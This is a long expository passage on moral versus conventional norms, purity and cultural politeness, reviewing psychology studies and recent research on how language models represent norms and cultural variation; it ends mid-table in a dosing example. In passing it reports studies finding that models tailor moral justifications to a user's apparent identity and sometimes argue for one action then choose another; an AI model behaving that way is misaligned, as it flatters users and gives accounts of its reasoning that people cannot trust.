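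Participants first heard some of the stories that Turiel's group had used, then stories about acts meant to be offensive but harmless. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, and then doesn't. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. Adults also heard about a man who buys a dead chicken every week, has sex with it, then cooks and eats it. Philadelphia's school board would not let the researchers read the kissing story to public-school children.

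The interviewer asked whether the act hurt anyone, whether it would bother the participant to see it, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. The interviewer also described two foreign countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK or one was bad. This wording makes it fairly clear that people in the first country accept the act, so it mostly avoids the ambiguity that Quintelier and Fessler found in Turiel's question about other places.

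The table shows how often participants said that one of the two customs was bad, averaged over the harmless stories.

| City | Poorer adults | University students | Public-school children | Private-school children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | 70% | 26% | 93% | 82% |
| Porto Alegre | 64% | 29% | 86% | 58% |
| Philadelphia | 63% | 14% | 72% | 25% |

On his website, Haidt says the study found much more variation between social classes than between Brazil and the United States. That is true of the adults, who differed by at least 35 percentage points between classes in every city, but by no more than 15 points between cities within the same class. It fits the children less well, because private-school children in Recife and Philadelphia differed by 57 points, more than rich and poor children did in any city.

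Adults named someone other than the person acting whom the act might harm in only 13% of cases, and a few of them resorted to saying that the flag itself was hurt. The researchers then kept only the answers of people who said that the act hurt nobody but would bother them to see. In Philadelphia, poorer adults still called one custom bad in 60% of the remaining answers, compared with 10% for students. In the groups that condemned the acts most, whether an act bothered people predicted whether they called one custom bad better than whether they saw a victim did. Among the students, seeing a victim was the better predictor.

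The figures in the table show the class difference even without the question about punishment, which Turiel's colleagues don't count. A bigger problem is that the interviewers never asked whether an authority could make the act all right. Students may also have been more reluctant to criticize foreigners. Only 67% of the Philadelphia students called it a bad custom to push children off swings, compared with 87% of the city's poorer adults. That 20-point difference can explain some of the 49-point difference on the harmless stories, but probably not all of it.

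### Disgust, or harm after all?

Nichols, who had asked about the dinner guest who spits in his water, proposed that strong feeling, rather than harm, leads people to give the answers that Turiel's test counts as moral. People whose questionnaire answers showed they were easily disgusted rated the spitting as more serious and were less willing to excuse it if the hosts allowed it. Nichols concluded that Turiel's questions pick out "norms with feeling", which include rules against both harm and disgusting behavior.

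According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edward Royzman and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2009 and asked whether the guest's action had negatively affected anyone. They found that 71% of participants said it had affected the other guests, and these participants were more likely to think it wrong even if the hosts allowed it. In a second experiment, participants filled in the disgust questionnaire two weeks before reading the story, so that the story could not influence their answers. Disgust no longer predicted whether they would call the act wrong in a place where people accepted it, but seeing harm did. Royzman's group suggested that humans may have evolved something like Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, a built-in rule against harming people that no authority can suspend.

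This explains the water glass better than it explains the chicken, because Haidt did ask about harm, and the class difference remained after he excluded everyone who saw any. In 2014, Royzman and two other colleagues tried to explain that difference. Some acts upset people only because a local rule exists, as pajamas may upset people in an office where suits are expected. To recognize this, a person has to imagine a place without the rule, which some people are less inclined to do. The researchers used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. People who did badly on it were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even in a culture whose members had all agreed to allow it. The researchers speculated that "cognitive limitations" linked to poverty explained the answers of Haidt's poorer participants.

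The encyclopedia objects that they could have tested this explanation on richer and poorer people but did not. Haidt's own figures also count against it. Only 10% of poorer adults in Philadelphia called either country's custom bad in the story about school uniforms, so they had no trouble imagining other rules there. Yet 57% called one country's custom bad when the story was about eating the dog, and 87% when it was about the chicken. The explanation fits the public-school children in Recife better, since 87% of them condemned one country's custom even in the story about uniforms.

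### Mongolia, China and the trouble with strange stories

Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues have come closest to a fair test. In studies published in 2016 and 2020, the first in Mongolia, they used stories like Haidt's, including one about defecating in a Buddhist temple. They asked participants whether the act harmed anyone, then asked Turiel's questions about authority and other places. Participants gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they had called harmless. According to the encyclopedia, the matter is still unsettled because so few studies have been this careful.

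Emma Buchtel and her colleagues studied vocabulary instead. For *Immorality East and West* (2015), they collected examples of "immoral" behavior from people in China and in Western countries. The Westerners mostly used the word for harmful acts, whereas the Chinese were more likely to use it for uncivilized ones, such as spitting in the street. This difference may reflect the meaning of the word more than people's moral views. The Chinese *budaode* may not mean quite the same thing as "immoral", and someone who uses it for spitting may have a stronger word for murder. A company that asks a model in both languages whether an act is immoral could therefore be comparing answers to two different questions.

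In *Impure or Just Weird?* (2015), Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney found that the purity stories in common use were both stranger and less serious than the harm stories. People may therefore react differently to the two sets because the purity stories are odd, not because they concern purity. This is a fair criticism of the chicken story, but it doesn't apply to the story about the widow, who is eating an ordinary meal.

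Gray also thinks people see harm in nearly everything they call immoral. *The uncensored truth about morality* (Schein, Goranson and Gray, 2015) describes British restrictions on pornography in 2014 that covered acts such as consensual spanking. The film censors said the restrictions protected children, while critics said the acts were harmless. If people tend to find a victim for whatever they already condemn, they may see harm because they condemn the act, rather than condemn it because they see harm. That would weaken both Royzman's findings and Turiel's reply about the widow.

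Some purity norms clearly rest on beliefs about harm. But many people also condemn acts they call harmless, even when the acts take place in other countries, so developers should expect many of their users to do the same.

### The charge against AI systems

Most of the groups that took a permissive view of Haidt's stories were university students. Psychologists describe the populations they usually study as WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Education and wealth seem to have mattered at least as much here as being Western, since students in Recife answered more like students in Philadelphia than like poorer adults in their own city. Critics can turn this into an argument against AI systems:

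1. If an assistant's makers define moral norms by harm, fairness and rights, it will treat a purity norm that protects none of these as a local custom.
2. Many people regard such purity norms as binding on everyone, like the rule against cruelty.
3. The makers' definition fits the judgments of a WEIRD minority, and they have taken it for granted instead of defending it.
4. The assistant therefore imposes that minority's boundary of morality on everyone else.

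In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Haidt makes a similar charge against psychology. He writes that Kohlberg's framework defined morality as justice from the start, so research based on it was bound to support secular and egalitarian views. He writes that Turiel's work had similar political implications.

The argument is a valid objection to how an assistant describes people. If a user asks why families in Bhubaneswar object to a widow eating fish, an assistant that answers that it is just their custom misreports what the families think. The assistant can easily correct this by explaining what they believe about the widow's husband.

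But the argument does not show that an assistant should obey purity norms. Frankena's distinction implies that a norm can belong to morality and still be mistaken. In one of Shweder's stories, a husband beats his wife "black and blue" for going to the movies a second time without telling him, and participants in Bhubaneswar tended to find this acceptable. Their judgment was also a moral one, but an assistant has no reason to act on it.

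### What language models have learned

The model underlying an assistant may have learned from its training text that people treat the sacred differently from etiquette, whatever the assistant's makers assume. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of 14 openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which Haidt and others developed partly from Shweder's ideas, and which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

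Each layer of a model represents a text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over stories about a concern such as sanctity, then subtracted the average for stories about breaches of convention, a comparison they based on Turiel's distinction. For sanctity, the result was a direction in the model's internal space along which violations of the sacred differ from bad manners. To check such directions, they measured how far Reddit posts lay along them, and found that the models separated the five concerns much as human readers had. When they pushed a model along one of these directions, its moral answers shifted as expected.

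The models learned to separate the concerns before their developers trained them to act as assistants, and that later training changed the pattern only selectively. So these models distinguish sacred matters from conventions such as school uniforms. If a finished assistant treats a purity norm as mere custom, the cause is more likely its later training or the company's policy than a failure to learn the difference.

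Yu and colleagues also take their result as support for the theory that morality has several distinct foundations, and against theories like Gray's that reduce it to harm. This doesn't follow, because a model trained on a lot of text about sin and cruelty will learn to tell the two subjects apart, even if everyone who condemns sin does so because they think it hurts someone. Gray and Keeney's criticism also applies, because the researchers built their stories from a standard set that includes one about a man who has sex with a frozen chicken.

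Some earlier studies they review are less reassuring. One found that models adapt their moral justifications to a user's apparent identity, so a user who sounds devout may hear more about the sacred than one who doesn't, though neither asked for it. Others suggest that training mainly on English text skews models toward WEIRD values. None of this shows how an assistant responds when a user asks for something sacrilegious.

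### A parody, a picture and a recipe

If a user wants a parody of the Quran to post on a local mosque's page and humiliate its worshippers, an assistant can refuse because that is harassment, without relying on a purity norm. Respect for persons already supports much of what believers ask of others, such as taking off their shoes in a temple. It also explains why an assistant should avoid casual jokes about scripture when a user asks a sincere question about her faith.

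A believer may think it wrong to mock God's word even in a notebook nobody else will read. An assistant with a harm-based policy will help write the mockery. That policy is a moral position, though its makers may call it neutral. John Stuart Mill held a similar position, as did the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. Haidt and colleagues explain that, on Feinberg's analysis, people should be free to commit harmless offenses in private. Secular users give up nothing under this policy, but some believers have to accept that a tool they use every day will also produce blasphemy.

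The position can still be defended, because no assistant could obey every religion at once. A Christmas carol that calls Jesus the son of God conflicts with Islamic teaching, so an assistant that tried to obey every religion would have to refuse to write such carols. If it followed only the majority religion in each country, it would hold converts and minorities to rules they reject. Believers can accept this reasoning without changing their view of blasphemy, because they too benefit when an assistant doesn't enforce other people's religions on them. But the assistant should treat all scriptures alike. If it parodies Genesis but refuses to parody the Quran, it is ranking religions, or its makers are afraid of one group's reaction.

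Sacred images are also difficult because believers disagree about what defiles them. In 1999 New York's mayor, Rudolph Giuliani, tried to cut off the Brooklyn Museum's funding over *The Holy Virgin Mary*, a painting by Chris Ofili that incorporates elephant dung. Ofili was raised Catholic. Someone who asks an image generator for a similar picture may be attacking a faith or criticizing it as a member of it. Wainryb points out in *Moral lives across cultures* that people dispute the meaning of their own culture's practices and sometimes try to subvert or change them. A company that blocked such pictures only in Catholic countries would mostly be stopping people who live among Catholics, including dissenting Catholics, while allowing the same pictures elsewhere. Helping someone smear dung on a statue in a parish church is different, because the statue belongs to the parish.

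The burden on dissenters is clearest with food. Suppose a widow in Bhubaneswar asks for a fish curry recipe. If the assistant refuses or reminds her of the local rule, it sides with her relatives. They lose nothing if she eats fish, but the rule restricts her diet for the rest of her life. Even the poorer adults in Recife called neither country's custom bad in 30% of their answers to Haidt's harmless stories, so no policy based on the local majority would suit everyone. A user in Riyadh who asks how to cook pork may be a Filipino nurse with no religious reason to avoid it, though whether she can legally buy it is a separate question.

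The charge of WEIRD bias is most useful in practice when a user holds the purity norm in question. Suppose a Muslim user tells a shopping agent to order halal chicken, and the store has run out. An agent that treats halal as a preference, like a favorite brand, may substitute ordinary chicken of the same weight and price. That could be worse for her than getting no chicken at all, and because the two look the same, she may not find out until after her family has eaten. The agent should treat the requirement as strictly as a peanut allergy and ask her before it substitutes anything. It can do this without deciding whether God requires halal slaughter.

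## What language models represent about kinds of norm and their variation

An agent that orders halal chicken for a user has to identify the request as a religious requirement rather than a taste. A system that varies its manners by country but keeps its morals fixed has to distinguish manners from morals, and it needs information about local manners. Recent experiments suggest that language models can usually identify what kind of norm applies, but are much less accurate about how norms differ between countries.

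### Does a model judge theft and rudeness with the same parts?

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". Researchers can find components inside the model that push it toward "justified" or "wrong", but it is harder to tell what those components respond to. They could be responding to moral matters in particular, to any judgment of conduct, or only to the word "morally".

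*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested these possibilities with 227 pairs of short phrases. The phrases in each pair are almost identical, but one is better by some standard. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking the child, and one etiquette pair contrasts greeting the host on arriving at a party with avoiding the host. Other pairs concern prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. Another 40 describe something good or bad without judging anyone, such as a harvest after rain or drought. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated from 0 to 3 how much each pair was a moral matter. The 80 moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the 107 pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

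The researchers gave these phrases to 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, and looked at their attention heads. A model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to a later one. A small model can have 512 of them. The researchers measured what each head contributes as follows:

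1. They ran the better phrase, about comforting the child, and saved each head's output.
2. They ran the worse phrase, about mocking the child, but replaced one head's output with the saved one.
3. They recorded how far the model's answer moved. The answer is the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 disapproving ones.
4. They repeated this for every head and divided the size of each head's effect by the total for all heads. If one head moves the answer by 0.06 and the effects of all heads add up to 0.60, that head has a 10% share.

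In tests with an earlier set of phrases, ten attention heads in each model had seemed to be moral ones. If these heads dealt specifically with morality, they would have a larger share of the effect when the model judged a moral wrong, such as mocking a child, than when it judged a breach of another norm, such as a guest avoiding the host. But pooled over the 14 models, their share on moral pairs divided by their share on other normative pairs was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Disabling the ten heads removed about a fifth to a quarter of a model's preference for the better phrase, and the reduction was at least as large for other norms as for moral ones.

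The heads do not even seem to be specific to norms. Without the word "morally", they had the same share when someone won or lost a raffle, which is a matter of luck rather than conduct.

Yet the same models could identify which standard was involved. When Liga and colleagues had them complete a phrase with "is a matter of", after five examples, the most probable of the five standards matched the annotators' choice 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The models could also distinguish cases that differ only in who might get hurt, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. In 84% of such comparisons, they gave more probability to words such as "morality" when the risk fell on someone else.

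Sackris cited shared brain areas as evidence against the moral–conventional distinction, but a model can use the same attention heads to judge theft and rudeness and still classify only theft as a moral matter. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also found that models' representations of different moral concerns share something that distinguishes them from representations of nonmoral concepts. The two results are compatible because how a model represents a concept is separate from which components produce its verdicts.

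A developer should be more concerned that information about the standard has so little influence on the verdict. In seven of the eight smaller models tested, removing or swapping the internal direction that carries this information reduced the preference for the better moral phrase by only 2 to 11%. So a model that correctly labels a rule as etiquette may still judge people who break it much as it judges people who break a moral rule.

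We don't know whether any of this holds for the largest models. The pattern was the same from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but the leading commercial models are probably far larger, and many reason at length before they answer. The experiment also did not use the chat format, so it shows how the small models finish an English sentence, not how they answer a user. When the models had to choose between two labeled options instead, the ten heads mattered more than every random set of ten in only about half of the models.

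### Turiel's questions, put to a model

A model might classify greeting the host as a matter of manners and still treat it as required everywhere. Turiel's questions about authority and other places would test this, but no one seems to have published results from the full interview on a current model. The closest study is *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), in which GPT-4 explained its verdicts on moral and conventional transgressions. A good explanation of why wearing pajamas to school is wrong doesn't show whether GPT-4 would still call it wrong if a teacher allowed it.

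A developer could easily run the interview, but should write new stories for it, because the stories about the swing and the pajamas are probably in the model's training text, along with the answers that psychologists expect. The developer should also say in the questions that people in the other country accept the act.

The reasons models give are a poor check on their answers. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat (2026) sorted more than 600 responses from 13 models by Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Regardless of model size, almost all the responses sounded like the two highest stages, at which people appeal to principles that stand above existing law. Most human adults are at the stage below. Some models argued for one course of action and then chose another. Turiel could use a child's talk of harm as separate evidence that the child was making a moral judgment, but a model may talk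 about harm simply because its training rewarded such talk.

A model's actions can also differ from its moral verdicts. In *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, whose title recalls one of Haidt's stories, GPT-5 consistently condemned morally questionable acts but often helped with them when asked. It refused completely only in a comparison case where the user openly stated a malicious purpose. The paper presents this as a failure to act on moral judgments, but a harm-based policy requires helping with acts that harm nobody. Someone can find eating the family dog revolting and still tell a neighbor how to cook it. The result would be alarming if GPT-5 had been as helpful with acts that hurt people.

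### Estimating norms in 90 societies

A model can know that a norm is a convention and still not know how to follow it abroad. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models predict everyday norms within a single country better than individual people do. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) describe such a result for the United States, then ask whether models also know how norms differ between societies.

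Researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average ratings in a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, then compared the estimates for each society with the survey results. Participants had rated 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party or bargaining in a restaurant, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario combined one of 15 everyday behaviors with one of 10 situations.

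The models were good at estimating which scenarios a given society finds more acceptable. Within a society, their estimates correlated with the survey at .83 to .87 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. They were much worse at estimating how societies differ in their judgments of the same scenario.

Invented ratings of one scenario in three countries illustrate two ways to misestimate differences between countries. The standard deviation measures how spread out the ratings are, and the compression ratio is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by that of the survey ratings.

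| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Standard deviation | Compression ratio | Correlation with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | | |
| Model X | −0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Model Y | −0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Both models underestimate the differences between countries by about the same amount. But Model X puts the countries in the right order and at the right relative distances, so a developer could correct its estimates by multiplying them by a little more than two. Model Y wrongly ranks B as the most permissive country instead of C, and multiplying its estimates would make that error larger.

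The real models are more like Model Y. Their average compression ratios were 0.43 to 0.49, so they estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Their average correlations with the survey's pattern of differences were .23 to .33. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for random error in the survey, these figures rose only slightly, to ratios of 0.47 to 0.54 and correlations of .26 to .40.

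Accuracy varied widely by behavior. GPT-5's correlation was .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but .12 for bargaining and .07 for talking. All four models did best on behavior that people tend to object to as vulgar. The researchers suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgarity, so more of those differences end up in training text. They call this explanation provisional because they studied only 15 behaviors. If it is right, models may be least accurate about the norms that everyone in a place takes for granted, which are the ones a foreigner most needs help with.

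The models' errors were also smaller for more developed societies, but most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's ratings were and how widely they varied between scenarios. The difference is therefore weak evidence of a bias toward rich countries.

When the prompt named no country, three models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. The models' estimates for the United States may be inaccurate. Their answers were closer to the actual survey responses from at least three other societies than to those from the United States, and for one model, 23 other societies were closer.

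Norms also change, and most of the models were bad at identifying the direction of change. For 26 of the societies, the researchers could compare the survey with one from about twenty years earlier. Guessing that every scenario had become more acceptable would have been right about 56% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 65% of the time, and the other three models 46 to 52%.

Most of the survey's participants were students, and the samples did not represent whole populations. But students gave almost the same average ratings as the full samples, and telling GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings hardly improved its accuracy. The companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

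### Asking in the local language

A model might represent Turkish norms more accurately than its English answers show. Eriksson and colleagues tested this by asking models about 16 societies in the languages of their surveys. The average correlation rose by .04 to .12, depending on the model, and the estimated differences between societies grew. In Claude Opus 4.6, the compression ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, but the correlation rose only from .24 to .29. Its estimates now differed between societies almost as much as the societies themselves do, but were only slightly more accurate about which ones were stricter.

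Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the differences between the two countries, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. A model would produce this result if it associated Arabic with a general Arab culture and contained little information about either country.

The language a story is written in can also change a model's judgment of it. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) collected models' ratings of the same stories in nine languages. When a story was ambiguous, models rated acts such as officials preying on citizens as markedly less acceptable in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. The models may have learned four cultures' views of corruption, or they may tend to answer more leniently in some languages. Distinguishing between these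 explanations would require a survey of Danish, Japanese, Hindi and Bengali speakers.

### Advising people and dealing with them

An assistant can get a local norm wrong in its advice or in its own conduct. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng and colleagues separate norms between people from norms between a person and an AI. If a user in Santiago asks when to arrive at a business meeting, the assistant needs to know a norm it will never follow. A Canadian norm against raising someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited applies to both advice and conduct. The assistant should know it when advising a newcomer to Toronto, and should not ask a Canadian user about her salary for no reason.

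They wrote prompts that tested both, some naming the country and some not. The table shows how often each model broke a relevant norm.

| Model | Norms between people, no country named | Country named | Norms between a person and an AI, no country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

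Naming the country improved Gemini's advice but made Claude's slightly worse, and it barely affected how any of the models treated the user. These are old models, and other language models judged their responses, so the exact rates matter less than the comparison. Testing whether an assistant can describe French manners doesn't show whether it follows them.

The norms between a person and an AI are also hard to look up, because existing collections mostly record what people expect of one another. People may expect something different from a machine, such as more deference. For example, a Singaporean norm requires people to address the eldest member of a household politely, but a grandmother in Singapore may not want her smart speaker to talk to her as a grandson would.

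### When the user would rather not

Even when a model represents a local norm accurately, its answers depend on how much weight it gives that norm. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models situations in which a norm conflicts with what someone wants. For example, Ethiopians may expect a guest to eat from the shared dish, but the guest would be more comfortable with a separate portion. The models had to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

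The models differed widely. Llama allowed the preference most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini, while Mistral almost always chose the norm. Mistral did so even when both people would have preferred to ignore it, which is hard to defend. If host and guest would both rather use separate plates, neither gains from sharing, and the guest can hardly show disrespect by doing what the host wants.

Models were also more willing to allow the preference when the story was set in a Western or Latin American country than when it was set in most of Asia and the Middle East. This could reflect real knowledge, since some societies do tolerate less deviation from their norms. It could also be a stereotype, in which case a woman in Seoul who wants to skip a custom would get less support from her assistant than a woman in Sydney because of what the model assumes about Koreans.

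Borah and colleagues also put such choices to people in five countries, who agreed with one another least when judging their own culture, perhaps because they know from experience how negotiable their own customs are. The models could match the majority's choice but were bad at predicting how divided people were, with a correlation of .24 at best. An assistant that presents a custom as settled may therefore misinform the user even when it describes the custom correctly.

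### When is a local guess better than none?

A company may let its assistant vary some behavior by country, but whether the assistant should do so depends on how good its guesses about each country are. In the example with three countries, a system that ignores the country and uses the overall average, 0, everywhere has squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. Model Y's estimates have squared errors of 0.36, 0.25 and 1.21, which add up to 1.82, only 9% less.

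If a system knows the overall average, its squared error when it guesses by country is 1 + *k*² − 2*kr* times its squared error when it ignores the country, where *k* is the compression ratio and *r* is the correlation. Local guesses therefore help only if *r* is more than half of *k*. Based on the averages that Eriksson's team measured for English prompts, local guesses would reduce Gemini 3.1 Pro's squared error by about 9% and GPT-5's by 2 or 3%, and would not help Claude Opus 4.6. These estimates are rough because the averages hide large differences between behaviors. For example, with a ratio of about one half, the correlation has to exceed about .25. GPT-5's correlation would be well above that for kissing and flirting, but below it for bargaining and talking.

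So for many everyday norms, an assistant that uses what it already knows to adapt to the user's country may do no better than one that treats everyone alike. Users could also find an assistant that gets their own culture wrong more annoying than one that just seems foreign. The company can give the assistant reliable local information, checked by people who live in the country. Without that information, the assistant can choose behavior that is acceptable almost everywhere, or ask the user. If a user moving from Algiers to Riyadh wants to know whether she may bargain in a Riyadh restaurant, the assistant should say that it isn't sure and suggest that she ask a colleague.

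## Politeness, directness and register

Politeness is the clearest candidate for behavior that should vary by place. People need ways to show one another respect, the ways are largely arbitrary, and nobody loses anything if an assistant writes *vous* to a stranger in Paris and "you" to one in Boston. An assistant can say that it doesn't know whether people bargain in Riyadh restaurants, but it can't put off deciding how polite to be, because every sentence it writes is formal or familiar, blunt or soft. But softer wording can change what a message says as well as how polite it is.

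### Brown and Levinson's formula

The best-known theory of politeness comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. In *Universals in language usage* (1978), they studied three unrelated languages and found that their speakers soften remarks in very similar ways. They reissued the work as a book, *Politeness*, in 1987.

They explained the similarity by what they called face, the public self-image that everyone wants to keep. Positive face is the wish for other people's approval, and negative face is the wish to be left free to act. Many ordinary remarks threaten one or the other. A request presses on the hearer's freedom, for example, and a correction suggests disapproval. Brown and Levinson called such remarks face-threatening acts and described five ways of handling them. In *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, Dimitrova-Galaczi illustrates the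 first four with dirty dishes:

1. Say it baldly: "Wash the dishes."
2. Appeal to closeness (positive politeness): "How about washing the dishes for us?"
3. Acknowledge the imposition (negative politeness): "Could you do the dishes?"
4. Hint: "I wonder if we have any clean dishes."
5. Say nothing.

The heavier the act, the further down the list a speaker should go. Brown and Levinson calculated its weight, *W*, by adding three things:

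*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

*D* is the social distance between speaker and hearer, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is how serious an imposition the act is in their culture.

Suppose a junior accountant needs someone to check a ten-page report this evening. She could ask a friend at the next desk or the head of another department, whom she has never met. The scores below are invented and range from 1 to 5.

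| Hearer | *D* | *P* | *R* | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend at the next desk | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Unknown head of department | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |

Suppose also that people use positive politeness for totals up to 6, negative politeness for 7 to 12, and a hint or silence for anything higher. She can say to her friend, "Be a hero and read this for me tonight?" She should write the head of department something like, "I'm sorry to trouble you, and I'll understand if you don't have time, but could you possibly look at this?" In a country where people are less willing to give up their evenings, *R* might be 5. The totals become 7 and 14, so she should apologize even to her friend and probably shouldn't ask the head of department at all.

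If the theory is right, an assistant could use one formula everywhere and change only the values of *D*, *P* and *R*. But combining them into a single total loses information. With the original *R*, the total is 8 both for a manager she has worked with for years (*D* = 1, *P* = 4) and for a stranger of her own rank (*D* = 4, *P* = 1), yet she might joke with the manager but probably not with the stranger.

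### "Today is Saturday"

The linguists Sachiko Ide and Yoshiko Matsumoto objected that the theory misdescribes Japanese. Matsumoto's example, which Dimitrova-Galaczi reports, is the sentence "Today is Saturday". A speaker who says this requests nothing of the hearer and criticizes nobody, so there is no face threat to soften. A Japanese speaker still has to end the sentence with *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, and each ending implies a different relationship with the hearer. Ide argued that speakers choose such forms by *wakimae*, or discernment, recognizing their place relative to others and speaking as that place requires. On her view, a clerk who uses an honorific to a customer is following a social rule, as he does when he wears the shop's uniform, rather than calculating how to get what he wants.

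Other linguists have tried to combine the two accounts. O'Driscoll treats the difference as one of degree, since some forms leave the speaker more choice than others. Gabriele Kasper points out that every language has forms that mark social position, such as "sir" and "Professor", but languages differ in how far they require them. This seems right. A Japanese employee who wants a favor from her boss has to use the proper verb endings, but she can still choose whether to apologize, hint or wait for a better day.

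The objection matters to developers because an assistant writing in Japanese can't leave its relationship with the user vague, as it can in English by aiming for a neutral tone. Even a sentence about the weather has to signal that relationship. The assistant's closest human counterpart is probably someone serving a customer, so the polite form *desu* is a sensible starting point.

### What an assistant has to handle

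Many European languages have two words for "you". An assistant writing in German has to choose between the formal *Sie* and the familiar *du*, and the right choice in a bank may be wrong in a video game. The rules also differ by region within a language. Many people in Bogotá say *usted*, the formal word in most Spanish-speaking countries, to their brothers and sisters, while Argentines use *vos* where Spaniards use *tú*. An assistant that followed the same rules with all Spanish speakers would sound odd to many of them.

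*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (Braun, 2026) distinguishes respectful, humble and polite forms in Japanese, which depend on whom the speaker is addressing and whom the verb is about. A receptionist uses respectful forms for her company's president when she talks to a colleague. When a client calls, she uses humble forms for the president, because he belongs to her company and the client does not. An assistant that drafts her email therefore needs to know who works for whom.

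Braun tested whether a small Japanese model, TinySwallow-1.5B, responds to such differences. Each item described two situations that differed in one respect, such as the rank of the person addressed, and offered two ways to continue. The model's preference switched with the situation on 93% of the honorific items, 79% of the items about whose side someone is on, and 43% of the indirect refusal items. Braun attributes the low result for refusals to the test, because the polite and blunt refusals also differed in length. He wrote the items himself, 56 of each kind. They measure which of two sentences the model prefers, not how well it writes.

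Korean has six speech levels. In *LoCar*, the researchers first used language models to judge in-car assistants, but the judges mixed up the same two polite levels as the assistants. The judges' agreement with human raters on speech level rose from 0.69 to 0.94 when the researchers added a simple program that checks how each sentence ends. A company that relies on one language model to check another's Korean may therefore miss these errors.

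Persian *taarof* is harder to check from word endings. It is a system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they expect others to refuse, and refuse things they want. An Iranian taxi driver may refuse payment by telling the passenger to be his guest, but the passenger is expected to insist on paying.

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this with 450 scenarios. Each gives a place, two roles, some background and an opening remark, and the model replies in its role. Iranians would expect taarof in about 70% of the scenarios. In the rest it would be out of place, as when an employee offers her boss a special tea from her own culture and a refusal might seem disrespectful. Five native speakers reviewed the scenarios. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply met Iranian expectations, and it agreed with human judgments on 94% of a sample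 of 50. For comparison, three groups of 11 people answered 30 of the scenarios.

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as foreigners. Their better scores in the last column don't show that they could tell when to avoid taarof, because a model with no knowledge of taarof would answer directly and usually be right. A standard politeness checker missed the problem, because thanking the driver warmly and getting out of the taxi is polite by most standards. The checker rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of them met Iranian expectations where taarof was due.

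When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 each gained more than 30 percentage points. So these models had learned a good deal about taarof but did not apply it in English, even though the English prompts gave Iran as the setting. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

The test had models play people, so it doesn't show whether Iranians want taarof from a machine. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people relaxed norms of reciprocity when dealing with AI, and taarof is highly reciprocal. An assistant may not need to refuse a compliment three times, but it does need to understand taarof when it acts for someone. When asked the price, an Iranian shopkeeper may politely answer that the goods are nothing, and a shopping agent that took this literally would leave without paying.

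### Manner and substance

The shopkeeper's words and his message differ, and an agent has to respond to the message. The same distinction applies to what an assistant says. Suppose an adult with toothache tells an assistant that she is going to take two 500 mg paracetamol (acetaminophen) tablets every two hours. Here are three possible replies:

| Reply | What she is likely to conclude |
|---|---|
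| "No. That's an overdose. Leave at least four hours between doses, and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours." | Her plan is dangerous, and she knows what to do instead |
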